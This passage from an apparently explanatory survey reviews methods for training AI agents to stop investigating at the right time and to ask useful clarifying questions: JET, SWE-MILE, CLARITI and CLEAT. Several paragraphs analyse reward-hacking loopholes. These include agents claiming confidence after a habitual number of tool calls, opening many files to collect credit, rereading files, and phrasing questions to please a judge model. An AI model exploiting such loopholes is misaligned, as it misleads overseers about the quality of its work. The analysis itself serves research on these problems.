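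When Choi and colleagues trained Ministral on its own runs cut halfway through instead of at the golden step, it learned to answer too early, averaging only 6.82 tool calls, and its score fell to 29.68. Showing an untrained agent its remaining budget of tool calls didn't help either, and Qwen3-8B made up to 44% more calls.

JET targets over-investigation. During training, it needs a judge and something to compare the answers with, but it needs neither afterwards. Its main weakness is that the golden step marks the best answer in a particular run, which may still be bad. If the agent never finds the relevant code and its answers never improve, the golden step is step 0. The training example then shows an agent answering without looking and stating that it knows enough. Random variation in the judge's scores can also move the golden step earlier or later.

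An agent could learn to write a confident message after a typical number of tool calls without assessing what it had read. Choi and colleagues didn't examine which calls the trained agents stopped making, so they can't rule this out. They also didn't test the agents separately on questions that need unusually long investigation, which would have shown more clearly whether the trained agents stop too soon. Because the agents only answered questions, the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect edits.

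### Credit for finding files and fixing tests

SWE-MILE does train agents that edit code. Cui and colleagues kept the reward for the final result and added small credits for progress along the way. They measured progress with a "potential", a number that depends on how far the work has got. If Φₜ is the potential after step *t*, then

credit for step *t* = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁.

Over a whole run, these credits add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing extra by undoing progress and making it again. Cui and colleagues took the idea from 1999 work by Ng, Harada and Russell.

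The first part of the potential measures whether the agent has found the relevant files, which are usually the files the reference patch changes. A file scores 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its name has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. Each file keeps its highest score, and this part of the potential is the average score over the relevant files.

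In the shop example, the sales report is the only file that counts as relevant. This part of the potential has a weight of 0.05, so a search that lists the report earns 0.01 and opening it earns another 0.04. Opening it again earns nothing because the file's value is already 1. Reading the billing program also earns nothing because the reference patch doesn't change that program, even though the agent needs to see it.

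The second part measures the state of the hidden tests. If *p* is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and *b* is the share of the originally passing tests that now fail, then

test potential = *p* − 0.1 (if any test has broken) − 0.5*b*.

After each change to the repository, a second copy of the environment repeats the change and runs the hidden tests without showing the agent the results. The copy works in parallel and added only about two seconds to the average run. Cui and colleagues call this part "verification", but only changes to the code can affect it, so the agent earns no direct credit for running its own tests.

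Suppose the hasty edit to `month_range` fixes the one failing test but breaks 5 of the 100 others. The test potential rises to 1 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.875. Weighted at 0.2, it gives the edit a credit of 0.175. If the agent submits the edit, the run fails. When eight of the other 15 runs pass, the failure subtracts 0.53, which outweighs the credit. But if only one other run passes, the failure subtracts just 0.07, and training makes the hasty edit more likely.

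Each step also receives a share of the changes that follow it, because an early search may make a later edit possible. The share is 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ for a change *k* steps later. This reopens a small loophole, since rereading a file just before a complete fix earns 0.036, almost as much as the direct credit for opening the sales report the first time. The results suggest this did little harm.

| Training | Verified, resolved | Verified, turns | Pro, resolved | Pro, turns |
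|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |
| Without any progress credit | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| Without credit for files | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
| Without credit for tests | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
| Without credit for earlier steps | 61.4% | 94.4 | 38.3% | 89.2 |

Progress credit raised the resolution rate by more than four points on both benchmarks and prevented most of the growth in run length. On Verified, runs were still no shorter than the untrained model's. The credit for tests mattered more than the credit for files, and removing the credit for earlier steps made runs longer and less successful. Performance fell when either part of the credit had too much weight. Cui and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint, which probably inflates all the scores slightly.

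The file credit discourages editing before the agent has found the right code, and neither credit directly rewards repetition. The researchers need the list of relevant files and the hidden tests for every training task to calculate the credits. An agent could get the full file credit by opening as many files as possible, because the potential measures recall but not precision. It could also get credit for opening the right file without learning anything from it.

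Every task in the experiment needed a fix, so the results don't show whether SWE-MILE makes agents more likely to edit code that already works. The test potential is undefined when the code already works, because *p* is a share of the failing tests and there are none. Training on tasks like those in FixedBench would need a different formula.

### Rewarding questions that the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask the user for information that isn't in the repository before a separate coding agent starts work. They wanted its questions to be useful for the task and possible for the user to answer.

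To measure usefulness, they had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues with some kinds of information missing. They sorted the information into six kinds:

- what went wrong
- how to reproduce the problem
- what should happen instead
- how to implement the fix
- the software versions involved
- outside references

On 700 of the rewritten issues, an agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B resolved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

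The researchers then fitted statistical models that predicted success from the kinds of information present. They used Shapley values, which estimate an item's contribution to a prediction by averaging its effect over combinations of the other items. Information about the error had the highest average value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and outside references (0.036). The confidence intervals overlapped, so this ranking is tentative. The values also measure association, not causation, and don't show whether an item raised or lowered the prediction.

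A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Users can usually respond to "Share the stack trace", but may not be able to answer "What is the middleware execution order?" because they may never have seen those internals. The full issue only approximates what a real user knows.

CLARITI's reward was the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the issue hadn't already answered
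- the share that weren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user could answer
- the average usefulness of the information requested, based on the Shapley values.

If more than half of the questions failed either of the first two checks, the later scores were zero. Otherwise, a model could read that a build had failed with exit code 1 and raise its score by asking for the exit code, which the user can certainly answer. It could also ask for an error message on every issue.

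Vijayvargiya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000. They tested it on 250 shortened issues, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

| Source of questions | Tasks resolved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
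| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the usefulness score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The clearest difference was that 26.4% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. The number of questions may have stayed low partly because all four scores are averages or shares, so one good question scores as high as three.

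It is less clear whether training taught the model which questions users can answer. Nearly two thirds of its questions had no answer in the full issue, about the same as for GPT-5. Removing the answerability score cut the resolution rate by 12.4 points but lowered the share of answerable questions by only 3.2 points. Before reinforcement learning, the model had a slightly higher share of answerable questions than CLARITI, but its resolution rate was barely higher than when no questions were asked. The score may have improved the questions in a way this share doesn't measure, or the differences between versions may be partly due to chance.

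The method aims to keep an agent from starting work without necessary information and from burdening the user with poor questions. Training requires the full version of each issue. The reward depends on another model's judgement, so CLARITI could learn phrasing that the judge scores highly. The reward also doesn't directly measure whether an answer helped the coding agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered basing the reward on the agent's success but decided this would take too much computation, because every set of questions would need a full run.

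CLARITI asked no questions about one issue where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, which is encouraging. But every issue in the test had information missing, so a model that asked three questions about every bug report, complete or not, could have done equally well.

### Asking often and asking when needed

A test for needless questions needs to include complete requests as well as vague ones. Suppose an agent receives 80 vague requests and 20 complete ones. If it always asks a question, it catches every vague request but makes the right choice only 80% of the time. If it asks a question for 68 of the vague requests and 2 of the complete ones, it catches 85% of the vague requests but makes the right choice 86% of the time.

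*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained version of Qwen3-4B on IN3, a benchmark of everyday instructions, some vague and some complete. The trained model asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both kinds, it correctly chose whether to ask 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model. Other methods that asked about a similar share of the vague instructions were often much less accurate overall. The trained model's overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on the vague instructions, so it must have asked needless questions about at least 16% of the complete ones.

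CLEAT measures the value of a question by trying the task with and without it. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, the agent continues several times after asking and several times without being made to ask. Then

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after proceeding.

This estimates the value of information to the agent as it is, not to an ideal agent. Suppose two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. If the agent asks for the user's favourite airline, it learns something about the user, but the answer can't help it choose between the flights, so the question has no value. Asking when the user must arrive can settle the choice, but that question also has no value if the agent ignores the answer.

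The value of a question also changes as the agent improves. It rises if the agent gets better at using answers and falls if the agent gets better at working without them. Huang and colleagues therefore train the agent together with a small "controller" that predicts the value of each possible question and asks the best one if its predicted value is above zero. When they stopped updating the controller while the agent trained, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

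The method addresses both proceeding without a necessary answer and asking a needless question. It is harder to exploit than a reward for information gained, because a question is rewarded only if it improves the result. But the method accounts for the user's time only if the benchmark penalizes the agent for taking it. Without that penalty, even a tiny expected improvement justifies a question, much as a coding agent with no step penalty has no reason to skip another test.

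CLEAT also needs an environment that can restart a conversation from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is difficult with real people. Huang and colleagues used simulated users, and none of their tests involved repairing software. Asking at the right time also didn't guarantee that the trained agent asked about everything, and on another benchmark, AskMind, it obtained all the missing information in only 34.9% of tasks.
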